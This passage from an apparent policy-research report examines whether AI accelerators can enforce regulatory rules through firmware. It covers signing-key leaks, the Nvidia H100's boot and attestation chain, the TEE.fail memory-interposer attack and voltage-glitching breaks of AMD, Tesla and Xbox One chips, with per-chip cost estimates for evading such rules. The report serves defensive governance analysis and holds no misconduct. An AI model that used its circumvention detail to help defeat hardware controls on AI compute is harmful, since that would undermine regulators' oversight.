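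Companies hesitate to revoke keys that many people depend on. In 2025 Binarly found a Microsoft-signed program with a serious memory error that let attackers bypass Secure Boot on any PC that trusted the signing key. The same key signs the small program that starts Linux on PCs with Secure Boot, so revoking it would have stopped Linux from starting on many machines. The usual alternative is to block individual files by their hashes, which depends on everyone having the same list. For about six months in 2024 and 2025, the public list from the UEFI Forum, the standard's governing body, lacked entries that Microsoft had already added to its own.

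As with any other update, an owner who is using the leaked key to avoid a licence will refuse all of these remedies.

### Protecting the signing key

Preventing a leak is therefore much more valuable than cleaning up after it. A manufacturer can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that creates the key and signs files with it but never releases it. The manufacturer can also require several people or organisations to approve each signature, use a different key for each batch of chips, or record every signed firmware version in a public log that nobody can alter. The log constrains a chip's owner only if the chip refuses firmware that lacks proof of being in the log. The table shows how far each measure would have helped in the cases above, and how it would work against an insider or a government.

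| Failure | Security module | Several signatories | Key per batch | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies or publishes a key file (Lenovo, MSI, Clevo) | Prevents it | Prevents it if each signatory has a separate key | Limits the damage | Exposes use of the key |
| Maker ships a test key (PKfail) | No help if the maker never replaces the key | No help | Limits the damage | Could reveal the wrong key |
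| Chip's check is weak (AMD) | No help | No help | No help | Helps if the log uses a sound check |
| One employee signs modified firmware | Stops copying, not misuse | Prevents it | Limits the damage | Exposes it |
| Government orders the maker to sign | No help | Helps only if some signatories are beyond its reach | No help | Exposes that a new version exists |

Hardware security modules would have made the biggest difference, because the private keys in the Lenovo, MSI and Clevo leaks were ordinary files stored among source code and tools. The CERT Coordination Center describes using a module as the expected way to create a Platform Key. But an intruder who takes over the computer connected to the module can use it to sign files without seeing the key.

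Requiring several signatures protects against an intruder as well as a corrupt employee. In a hypothetical example, a chip requires firmware to be signed by three of five key holders, and a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any one key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three keys is about 0.12 per cent. They won't be independent if all five keys are in the same building or depend on the same brand of module. The signatories also need to check more than the version number to know what they are signing.

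Using separate keys limits the damage from a leak less than one might hope. MSI had 27 keys for signing updates to 57 products, but it kept them together, and the thieves took them all at once. Matrosov and Pagani note that using more Platform Keys limits the damage from each leak but makes the keys harder to track. Lenovo has used 178, whereas Acer has used seven. A covert project could also choose chips that match the key it has. If a manufacturer made a million accelerators and used a separate key for each batch of 50,000, a single leaked key would still cover five times the 10,000 chips in Petrie's scenario.

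Since early 2025, Linux has had something close to a public list of approved microcode patches for the affected AMD processors. It computes each patch's hash with a standard hash function and compares it with the list, so it rejects a forged patch even if the processor would accept the signature. This protects a server from an intruder who uses the normal update route, but the server's owner can remove the check from Linux. A rule enforced by the chip would therefore need an equivalent check in the chip itself.

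A log can't stop the first use of a stolen key either. An offline accelerator can check the log operator's certificate that a file is in the log, but not whether the operator shows everyone else the same log. Publicity hardly deters an owner who is already hiding the chips. It matters more to a manufacturer with a reputation to protect, and to foreign governments that want to know whether the manufacturer has secretly signed a firmware version without the rule.

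A government order is the hardest case because the key has not been compromised. The manufacturer's staff sign the new firmware through the proper procedure, and the chip correctly accepts it. If only the company's internal rules require several people to sign, the same order can force the company to change those rules. If the chip itself required signatures from organisations in different countries, a single government would find it harder to force a change, but any one of those organisations might be able to block an urgent security fix. Who should hold such keys is as much a political question as a technical one. A log containing only the hash of each version would show outsiders that a new version exists, but they would need the firmware itself, and preferably its source code, to check whether it still contains the rule.

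## Firmware checks and attestation on Nvidia's H100, 2022 to 2025

Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator launched in 2022, already has a boot ROM, signed firmware, a secret key stored in fuses and a way to attest to its own state. Nvidia designed much of this for confidential computing, which lets a customer use a rented server without trusting the company that runs it. For example, a bank renting an H100 from a cloud provider might want proof that the provider's staff can't read its data.

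The H100 can't give that proof alone. The bank's program starts on the server's main processor (the CPU), inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The virtual machine checks the H100's attestation and then encrypts the data it sends to the chip.

Nvidia has published only outlines of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed what they could of the rest. They recorded the traffic between an H100 and its partly open-source driver and compared it with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts. The chip's firmware is closed, so they had to infer some of what happens inside it.

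### How the H100 starts

The H100 contains several small control processors in addition to the circuits that do the AI work. According to an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP) and then a security processor called SEC2. Some systems also have an external root of trust, a controller made by Microchip that starts before these processors.

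Both the external Microchip controller and the FSP's boot ROM check the signature on the FSP's firmware. Someone who bypassed the controller by tampering with its wires would still face the boot ROM's check inside the H100.

The GSP initialises the GPU and manages its resources. Its firmware usually comes with Nvidia's driver, so it starts out as a file on the owner's computer:

1. The driver puts two firmware images, a small loader and the much larger resource manager, into the server's ordinary memory.
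2. It sends the FSP the loader's location, with hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the loader, checks Nvidia's signature on it and allows it to run.
4. The loader reserves some of the GPU's memory, copies the resource manager there and checks that too.
5. The GSP starts running the resource manager.

The chip first makes a copy of the file that the owner can't reach, then checks the copy. If it checked the file in the server's memory, which the owner controls, the owner could replace the file after the check.

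Under this arrangement, Nvidia could easily distribute an on-chip rule by adding it to the resource manager and shipping it with the next driver. But the owner chooses which driver to install, so rollback protection would have to block older drivers. The reconstruction by Gu and colleagues doesn't cover rollback protection.

The last of the three processors, SEC2, handles much of the work specific to confidential computing. It verifies signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes the GPU's memory when a customer no longer needs it. It probably also switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the attestation reports. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 does both, but Nvidia's engineers said in a 2023 talk that the FSP does.

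Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved functions from one processor to the other during development. They consider the difference unimportant for security because a customer has to trust both processors anyway. It would matter more to an auditor of an on-chip rule, who would need to know which firmware to inspect. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 also happens inside the chip, where outsiders can't observe it.

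### The device key and the report

Nvidia burns a different Device Identity Key into the fuses of each H100 during manufacturing. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read this key. At start-up, the GPU computes an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, an approach similar to DICE. It then uses the device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

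A program in the customer's virtual machine acts as the verifier. It collects a chain of five certificates, which should lead from the attestation key back to Nvidia. The GPU supplies two and the driver supplies three. Since an attacker may have altered the driver, the verifier replaces the last certificate, Nvidia's root, with its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

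The verifier then requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also gives the versions of the driver and the card's start-up firmware, so the verifier can download Nvidia's signed list of correct values for them. If any measurement differs from the list, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

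A successful check is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running approved firmware. It doesn't show which building or computer the GPU is in, or what the GPU is calculating. The check also depends on Nvidia, which runs the revocation server and publishes the correct values. A regulator that wanted to judge the firmware independently would need its own list of correct values, and would have to inspect each firmware version before adding it.

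### Whom the design protects

According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for the H100's confidential mode assumes an attacker who can control the server's operating system and start-up firmware, read and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, install new firmware on the card, or pull the card out. The attacker can also use the baseboard management controller, a small computer through which administrators manage a server remotely.

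The threat model excludes opening the chip's package to probe the wires or memory inside. Gu and colleagues explain that modern packaging makes this difficult and that the attempt would probably destroy the chip. The exclusion is reasonable for a bank whose data is on one particular H100, but less so for an on-chip rule, because an owner with 10,000 chips could destroy 100 of them, only one per cent of the total, while looking for an attack that would work on the rest.

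The design also trusts the customer's virtual machine, which has full power to configure the GPU. In a cloud, the customer and the server's operator are different parties, and the encryption protects the customer's data from the operator. A covert project would be both customer and operator, so it would already have access to its own data and the encryption wouldn't constrain it. For an on-chip rule, the useful protections are those that Nvidia's hardware and signed firmware impose on everyone.

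Some of the H100's protections also work only in confidential mode, which is optional. In ordinary mode, an administrator can read and change the registers that control the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register locations. Roughly 333,000 returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode, because a firewall hid the rest. They could not determine what most of the 1,042 do, and asked Nvidia to explain why those registers need to stay visible. If an on-chip rule depended on any of these settings, the firewall would have to protect them in both modes.

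Denial of service is also outside the threat model, so an attacker who controls the server can always stop the GPU from receiving messages. A regulator's rule therefore shouldn't rely on sending the chip a command to stop. Petrie's licences avoid this problem because the chip stops by itself unless a new licence arrives.

### Known weaknesses

Gu and colleagues studied six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found at least a minor weakness in five and couldn't assess the sixth, which runs through closed Nvidia software. The most significant weakness affected commands from the driver to the GSP. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but not the markers that show which command comes next, so an attacker could try to repeat, reorder or drop commands without being able to read them.

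The team also found that the signals SEC2 sends when it has finished wiping memory were unprotected, so an attacker might falsify them. The team reported all its findings to Nvidia. These weaknesses could disrupt a customer's work or expose some information about it, but none made the H100 accept firmware that Nvidia hadn't signed.

A security notice from OSG (2026), a US consortium that supports research computing, describes a different problem in Nvidia's GPUs. The attack, GPUThor, is a form of Rowhammer, in which a program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. GPUThor causes several errors at once, which the GPU's error correction can't handle. The researchers used it to crash GPUs and gain administrator-level privileges, and they only needed to be able to run a program on the GPU.

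GPUThor matters here because a signature check doesn't detect changes made to firmware after the check. The H100 keeps the GSP's resource manager firmware in GPU memory, so an attacker who could change chosen bits there might alter it after it had passed. This is only theoretical, and the effects OSG lists don't include altered firmware.

Flaws in management controllers are less of a threat to the GPU's own firmware checks. Supermicro, for instance, signed the management firmware on some of its servers with a test key. Someone who took over the controller on such a server might be able to send new firmware to the GPU, but the GPU would still check Nvidia's signature. The danger would be greater if a rule relied on the controller to measure power use or pass on reports.

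### From Hopper to Blackwell

The confidential mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, at first worked with only one GPU per virtual machine, far too little for training a large model. Chutes, an AI computing company, describes a later mode that assigns all eight GPUs on a server board to one virtual machine. This mode encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, but Gu and colleagues note that it leaves the faster links between the GPUs unencrypted to preserve performance.

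Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is supposed to encrypt those links as well. It should also support Trusted I/O, which would let the GPU work directly with the virtual machine's private memory. Both generations currently exchange encrypted data through shared memory instead. Linux gained initial support for Trusted I/O in February 2026. The driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, while the FSP starts it on Hopper.

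Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in one procedure, for both the H100 and Blackwell's B200. The GPU's attestation depends on the CPU because the virtual machine collects the GPU's report, and the remote party relies on the CPU's attestation to know that the virtual machine did so correctly.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company showed that this reliance on the CPU was unsafe. Their attack, TEE.fail, is named after trusted execution environments, the general term for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe how they connected a circuit board called an interposer to a server's memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through it.

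Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron to assemble them. Huang's $50 board for the original Xbox had also cost less than commercial equipment.

Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers could therefore recognise a value they had seen before, even though the interposer couldn't decrypt it. Intel had used stronger encryption on earlier processors but gave it up to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

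They used this weakness to recover the key that certifies Intel's attestations. Each signature the CPU makes with that key needs a secret one-time number, like the one Sony reused on the PlayStation 3. The software processes this number a few bits at a time and looks up a table entry for each group of bits. The researchers learned what each entry looked like when encrypted, then watched which ones the software used.

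Suppose the software handles four bits at a time. The table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal a whole 256-bit number. With that number, an attacker can compute the private key from a single signature, as in the PlayStation 3 example. Intel's CPU used a fresh number for every signature, as Sony should have done, but the memory traffic revealed the number.

The attack also required full control of the server's software. The interposer could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the relevant data on that channel. They also had to pause the protected software at the right moments. An outsider would struggle to get such control, but the server's owner already has it.

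With the key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any attestation, including false ones about other machines. Intel's system still classified the CPU they had attacked as fully up to date. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's software, but it doesn't hide the signals on the wires.

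Two attacks from earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to the newer DDR5. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at about $1,000 and Battering RAM's at under $50. Battering RAM interfered with the memory, rather than just observing it, by making two addresses refer to the same place. This let an attacker read and change protected data on Intel processors and falsify attestations on AMD's.

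### Passing Nvidia's attestation

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. The confidential virtual machine normally prevents this because its approved software checks the GPU connected to it. But the researchers could forge the CPU's attestation, so they didn't need to run the approved software.

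They tested this on dstack, a tool for running applications in confidential virtual machines. Two applications, including an interface to a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. A user would have believed that the operator couldn't read their data when it could.

The attack did not involve the GPU's secure boot. The other computer's GPU reported its firmware accurately, and the researchers never made a GPU run altered firmware. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". The attack does undermine what a remote user can conclude from the GPU's report, but the GPU's signature remained sound.

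### The companies' replies

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of their protections. Intel restated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD added in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. CyberInsider reported that the researchers had notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August and that all three acknowledged the findings. Nvidia does not seem to have published its own response.

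Customers may have expected more from Nvidia, because *GPU TEE*, a set of technical notes on Nvidia's system, lists protection against interposers on memory connections among the company's goals. If *GPU TEE* is correct about this, Nvidia promised protection that depended on CPUs, although the makers of those CPUs had never promised that protection.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors. Against Battering RAM, Intel recommends a mode that detects altered memory, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. That mode would not stop TEE.fail from recognising repeated values, because TEE.fail only reads the memory.

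Some services have therefore started to check where a server is as well as what it runs. A service can accept only CPUs that it knows to be in secure buildings, or ask a cloud company to certify that it owns a machine. Microsoft and Google already provide partial evidence of this kind for machines in their own clouds (Rezabek 2026). The customer must then trust the cloud company to keep intruders away from the hardware, but does not have to trust it with the data.

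*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that people often mistake a report about a machine's software for evidence of who physically holds the machine. The distinction matters especially for AI chips, because a smuggler can't show that the chips are in a trusted company's building and doesn't want to.

### Rules with and without a remote verifier

TEE.fail would not remove a rule from the GPU's own firmware. If the GSP's firmware counted operations and stopped at a limit, it would keep doing so even if the owner forged reports about the server's CPU. To stop the counting, the owner would still have to bypass the GPU's signature checks.

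A rule that relies on a remote party is more exposed, but how much depends on what that party requires. Suppose a regulator issues a new licence only after a GPU has attested to its current firmware, and ties the licence to that GPU's device key. An owner who submitted a report from another GPU would get a licence that worked only on that other GPU. TEE.fail can't get around this, because it can't produce the GPU's signature.

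A regulator that wants to know what a GPU is being used for might require its owner to run an approved monitoring program in a confidential virtual machine. The evidence that this program is running comes from the CPU. An owner with one extracted Intel key could claim to be running it on every server while training a forbidden model.

TEE.fail starts with physical work on one machine, using equipment that costs under $1,000, but the attack scales because further forged reports take almost no extra work or money. A regulator might notice if thousands of servers presented the same CPU's identity, but the owner could extract several keys and spread the reports among them. A list of permitted CPUs in inspected buildings would be a stronger defence, but it would require inspections.

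The H100 would be harder to attack this way because its memory is inside the package, where a cheap interposer can't reach it. An attacker who extracted a GPU's device key could forge that GPU's attestation reports, but the GPU would still reject unsigned firmware. A flaw in the GPU's earliest boot code, like the one in the Nintendo Switch, could be much worse because it might let an attacker both bypass the rule and forge the reports.

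## Glitching attacks and the Xbox One, 2013 to 2026

Boot code with no bugs can still accept unsigned firmware if someone disturbs, or "glitches", the chip during the signature check. The Reset Glitch Hack did this to the Xbox 360 in 2011. Researchers later used related methods against AMD's server processors, Tesla's car computer and the Xbox One, whose designers had expected glitching and built the boot code to resist it.

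### Why a disturbance causes errors

A processor works in steps timed by its clock. Between two ticks, signals pass through chains of transistors, and at the next tick small storage cells capture the results. Designers leave enough time for the slowest chain to finish, plus a margin. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a dip in the power supply reduces that margin. If a chip ticks a billion times a second, each step lasts one nanosecond. If its slowest chain normally takes 0.8 nanoseconds, a dip that makes the transistors take 30 per cent longer to switch stretches this to 1.04 nanoseconds, and the cell captures the wrong value. A chain that normally takes 0.5 nanoseconds still finishes in time. A dip of the right depth therefore corrupts a few results, while a much deeper one crashes the chip.

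If a glitch corrupts the bits of an instruction, the processor carries out a different instruction. When the new instruction does nothing important, the effect is the same as skipping the original. A signature check typically ends with an instruction to stop if two values differ, and a processor that skips it continues as though they matched. Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (2023) that most faults are no use to an attacker, because the chip either crashes or continues normally. An attacker therefore usually has to repeat the glitch many times.

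Lowering the supply voltage is the cheapest method. The attacker can leave the chip in its package and seldom damages it, but the voltage drop affects everything on the same supply line, so the attacker has to aim by timing alone. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the package mainly affects the circuits beneath the coil, so the attacker has to find the right position as well as the right moment. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, note that such pulses are more targeted and need no contact with the chip, so moving the voltage regulator inside the chip would not stop them.

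A laser is even more precise. Its light frees electric charge in silicon and can switch on a transistor that should have stayed off. Metal wiring covers the front of a chip, so attackers usually shine infrared light through the back, after removing part of the package and sometimes grinding the silicon thinner. This takes laboratory equipment and can ruin the chip. On a large accelerator, the cooling system sits on the back of the chip, which makes a laser awkward to use on a chip that must then run at full power.

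Other methods change or read the circuit itself. A laboratory with a focused ion beam machine can cut a wire inside the chip, deposit metal to join two wires, or uncover a buried wire and read its signal with a fine needle. Chip makers use these machines to find faults in their own products. An edit is permanent, so unlike a glitch it doesn't need repeating at every start, but each chip takes separate skilled work and some won't survive it. The method makes more sense for reading something all the chips share, such as the boot ROM or a common key.

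Small transistors make the precise methods harder to use. The Xbox One's main chip has about 5 billion transistors on 363 square millimetres, or roughly 14 per square micrometre. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or roughly 98 per square micrometre. A laser spot one micrometre across would cover about 11 transistors on the console's chip and about 77 on the H100, so it is harder to disturb one transistor on the H100 without affecting its neighbours. The H100's narrowest wires are also much closer together, although those in the upper layers are far larger and easier to edit. Small transistors and closely spaced wires give little protection against a voltage dip, which doesn't have to hit a particular transistor.

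### AMD's security processor

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts first and manages the encryption of virtual machines. Its boot ROM loads a public key from a memory chip on the main board, compares the key's hash with a value in the ROM, and then uses the key to check other firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels, at the Technical University of Berlin, replaced the key with their own, signed their own firmware with it, and glitched the processor during the comparison. One wrong comparison was enough, because the later checks worked as designed but used the researchers' key.

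A regulator on the main board supplies the processor's voltage and adjusts it on the processor's instructions. The researchers sent the regulator their own instructions, using a microcontroller board that cost about $30. They also used a $12 device to rewrite the memory chip. They didn't need to know the ROM code. They could tell from outside whether a glitch had worked, because the processor kept reading from the memory chip only if it had accepted the key.

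For each processor, the researchers spent about half an hour narrowing down the timing and depth of the voltage dip by hand, then let the equipment try random combinations. The first success came within six hours on every model. After they narrowed the settings further, between 0.13 and 0.20 per cent of attempts worked. Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, mostly because the board could not restart any sooner. The average wait for a successful glitch was 13.5 minutes on the first Zen generation and 46.5 minutes on the third. AMD had launched its third-generation server chips in March 2021, five months before the researchers published.

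They could now run modified firmware that decrypted a customer's virtual machine, and they could read the secrets behind the chip's attestation keys. AMD had tried to limit the second kind of damage by tying those keys to the firmware's version number. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible, and hashes it once to get the secret for version 254, twice for version 253, and so on:

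secret for version v = the secret for version 255, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 10 can compute the secret for version 9 but not for version 11, because nobody can run a hash backwards. An attacker who exploits a bug in version 10 therefore can't forge a report from the corrected version 11. But the ROM reads the version number from the firmware file, and the researchers were now signing that file themselves. They labelled their firmware version 255. The ROM gave it the secret for that version, the highest, and from that they could compute the keys for every version AMD might release.

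Buhren and Krachenfels suggest deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, so that an attacker's code receives secrets it can't use to imitate AMD's code. However, every firmware update would then change the keys, even if the update had nothing to do with security.

To run altered firmware, an attacker has to glitch each server every time it starts, but a key from a single processor, bought for the purpose, can sign false reports about machines anywhere, much like the Intel keys that TEE.fail extracted four years later.

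AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. The researchers believed that every server processor of the three generations was vulnerable. They doubted that having the regulator authenticate each command cryptographically would help, since an attacker could replace the regulator. They were more hopeful about circuits that detect sudden voltage changes, and cited a 2020 Nvidia patent filing in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other. The filing doesn't show whether Nvidia's accelerators contain such a circuit, and the monitor may miss some harmful voltage dips.

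### Tesla's car computer

Two years later, Werling and colleagues used the same weakness to attack a Tesla's entertainment computer, which has a first-generation Zen processor. Tesla uses software to lock some features already built into the car, such as heated rear seats, until the owner pays for them. Earlier Tesla hackers had mostly tested what a thief or remote intruder could do. Werling and colleagues tested what the car's owner could do with physical access and plenty of time, which the owner of an AI chip would also have.

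The glitch gave the researchers full control of the entertainment computer, and they call the vulnerability "not software-patchable by anyone". Tesla was relieved that the glitch has to be repeated every time the computer starts. But one successful glitch was enough to enable the seat heaters, because that setting is stored in a different controller and stays changed after a restart.

Tesla had meanwhile closed this route. Since a release in late 2022, the controller has accepted a change to the seat heaters only if it carries a valid signature, so an owner who controls the entertainment computer must also find a flaw in the controller. An AI chip could protect a rule in the same way, by keeping the licence in separate hardware that the glitched processor can't rewrite. This works for a setting that the separate hardware enforces by itself but, as with the iPhone's Secure Enclave, it can't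 stop the glitched processor from doing work that doesn't need that hardware.

The researchers also extracted the secret that the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They conclude that locking hardware features in software gives people more reason to hack, which fits what happened when Sony removed Linux support from the PlayStation 3.

### The Xbox One's defences

Microsoft launched the Xbox One on 22 November 2013. Tony Chen, one of the engineers responsible for its security, described the design in talks six years later. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of one talk, compares the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory that must still open easily for anyone with the right key. A console has to withstand attacks by its owner, whereas PC security protects the owner from outsiders. The main chip therefore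 could not trust anything it read from flash storage, the hard drive or even its working memory, according to the summary of another talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019).

Microsoft designed the chip with AMD, and it also has a small security processor that starts before everything else. Most of the software above that processor was replaceable. According to *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of a talk at its conference, Microsoft signed each layer separately and tied it to keys that changed over time, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt or run the next. This scheme covered everything except the security processor's boot ROM.

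The ROM was therefore small and heavily reviewed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives its size as 64 kilobytes, of which about 19 are executable code. It required two kinds of signature on the next stage. It also had several defences against glitching:

- Random pauses meant that a given instruction ran at a different moment at each start. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog's detailed paraphrase of the talk, counts 37 pauses, which took up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions.
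- A memory protection unit divided the ROM's work into compartments, so code that went astray in one could not reach the others.
- Checkpoints kept a running hash of the steps completed and restarted the console if one was missing.
- Microsoft had removed the reset pin that attackers used on the Xbox 360, and had switched off the diagnostic codes that would have shown how far the start-up had got.

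For more than 12 years, nobody publicly got past all this.

### Two glitches in one start

In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss. He had begun work on it in early 2024 and, according to The CyberSec Guru, had never glitched hardware before, though he was known for his work on the original Xbox. He started by measuring the chip's power use for hints of what it was doing. An early glitch made the ROM skip the check that disabled the diagnostic codes, which let him see how far each boot got. He also found electrical signals that came a nearly constant time before the steps he wanted to disturb, so he could time his glitches despite the random pauses.

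Gaasedelen's first method got him into only one of the compartments, where his code could do almost nothing. He therefore added an earlier glitch that made the processor exit the setup of the memory protection unit before switching the unit on. A second glitch then struck while the ROM was copying the start of the next boot stage from storage. He had filled that part of the storage with his own data, and the fault made the processor continue from an address in this data and run it as code.

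All of this happened before the ROM checked a signature, so neither signature could stop the attack. Gaasedelen could decrypt every later boot stage and run any code he liked. Gaasedelen considers the attack unpatchable, as Schneier also reports, because it targets code fixed in silicon.

Published success rates for the attack differ. Semiconductor Engineering puts each glitch at about 1 per cent. If the two glitches are independent, both work in about one start in 10,000. DonanımHaber's *“Kırılamaz” denilen Xbox One 13 yıl sonra kırıldı* and the Russian site iGuides give one in a million. The CyberSec Guru reports that the finished attack succeeds within one to 30 minutes. An average wait of 30 minutes would require more than 550 restarts a second at one in a million, which is hard to believe, but between five and six a second at one in 10,000. The one-in-a-million rate may describe Gaasedelen's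 search for the right settings, and the one-in-10,000 rate the finished attack.

The search was much longer than the one for the AMD attack. Semiconductor Engineering describes campaigns of 100,000 to several million restarts, and the constant rewriting wore out several of the storage chips on Gaasedelen's test boards. Someone repeating the finished attack needs only a cheap microcontroller, a few other parts and basic soldering skills.

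Gaasedelen demonstrated Bliss only on the original 2013 model. Nobody has shown that it works on the Xbox One S, the One X or the newer Series consoles. Those use a second processor in the start-up checks, and *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists glitch protection as a feature of the One X. Circuits that detect voltage dips seem to have been available earlier, since The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had enabled them by the end of 2014. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the code that evaluates the detectors, but he hasn't tried it.

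If a manufacturer turns on a protection in its AI chips a year after launch, the first year's chips remain the easiest to attack, and a covert project trying to evade a rule can look for them on the second-hand market.

### What each chip costs

If an attempt takes *t* seconds and succeeds with probability *p*, the average wait is

*t* / *p*

For AMD's third generation, the formula gives 3.14 / 0.00129, or about 41 minutes, reasonably close to the 46.5 minutes the researchers measured. For the first generation, it gives about 27 minutes, twice the measured 13.5. The researchers explain that successes were not evenly spread over time, so the formula is only a guide.

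Designers like to make an attacker land several glitches because each extra one makes the attack much slower. Suppose each glitch works 1 per cent of the time and an attempt takes a fifth of a second. An attack that needs one glitch takes 20 seconds on average, one that needs two takes 33 minutes, and one that needs three takes more than two days. Slowing down restarts also helps. If the chip allowed only one attempt a minute, the two-glitch attack would take about a week, provided that the attacker couldn't also use a glitch to skip the delay.

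The wait comes back every time a chip restarts, and large training runs need many chips at once. If *N* chips are all trying in parallel, the slowest takes on average

(*t* / *p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*)

At AMD's 41 minutes, a server with eight chips would be ready after just under two hours and a cluster of 10,000 after about 6.7 hours. This delay would be a nuisance, but it is short compared with a two-month run. If a chip failed during the run, only that chip would have to repeat the 41-minute process.

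The cost of finding an attack (*F* in the earlier formula) is separate from the cost of repeating it (*cN*). Suppose an AI chip were as easy to glitch as AMD's processors, and a team spent $5 million finding the method. Fitting $42 of parts to each board might then take a technician four hours at $50 an hour. For 10,000 boards, that comes to $2.42 million, or $242 per chip. Including the search raises the cost to $742 per chip, about 6 per cent of the $12,300 price of an H20.

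Using a laser would change these numbers a great deal. If opening and attacking each chip took a day, 10,000 chips would occupy a single machine for 27 years. If the process destroyed one chip in ten, the lost chips alone would cost $12.3 million. The attacker would also have to repeat the attack each time a chip started, unless the first success made a permanent change. So a designer gets most of the benefit from ruling out the cheap methods, provided that opening one chip doesn't make the others easier to attack.

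### How long the locks lasted

The table counts from each device's launch to the first public method that the maker never fully closed on units already sold.

| Device | Launch | First lasting public break | Years held | Method | Could the maker patch units already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 0.5 | Secret key read from wires between chips | No |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2011 | 5.8 | Reset glitch | Not on slim models |
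| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4.1 | Repeated random number revealed the signing key | No |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | Two voltage glitches | No |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | Bug in the boot ROM | No |
| Apple A11 (iPhone 8, X) | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.0 | Bug in the boot ROM | No |
| Apple A12 (iPhone XS, XR) | September 2018 | June 2026 | 7.7 | Hardware bug and wrong setting in the boot ROM | No |
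| Apple A14 (iPhone 12) | October 2020 | None known | 6 so far | – | – |
| GeForce RTX 3060 | February 2021 | March 2021 | Under 0.1 | Signed driver without the full mining limit | No |
| AMD server chips, third Zen generation | March 2021 | August 2021 | 0.4 | Voltage glitch | No known way |
| GeForce cards with the revised limit | May 2021 | May 2022 | 1.0 | Mining software, probably by evading the detector | Only with drivers that owners could decline |
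| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | None known | 1.5 so far | – | – |

The times range from under a month to over 12 years, and an average would mean little. They also depend on what counts as a break. The Xbox 360 held for 5.8 years by this measure, but only about 15 months passed between its launch and the publication of a hypervisor bug that Microsoft later blocked. Chen said in 2019 that nobody had cracked the PlayStation 4 to enable piracy in almost six years, whereas Kotaku writes that people considered it jailbroken by 2016. The PlayStation 5 is missing because its leaked keys only decrypt firmware and its known jailbreaks rely on software that Sony can update.

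How long each device lasted also depends on how many capable people were trying to break it, which nobody recorded. The Xbox One is the most striking case. It lasted 12 years, partly because its design defeated every simpler approach, but Gaasedelen needed only about two of those years, working on a type of attack that was new to him. A commenter on Hacker News plausibly suggests that nobody had done it before because people could play most of the games on a PC and Microsoft offered a developer mode that let owners run their own programs on the console. If so, letting owners run their own programs may have protected the Xbox One for much longer than the three years it perhaps protected the PlayStation 3. AMD's processors, by contrast, had researchers working on them from the start, and the third generation lasted five months.

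### What this predicts for AI chips

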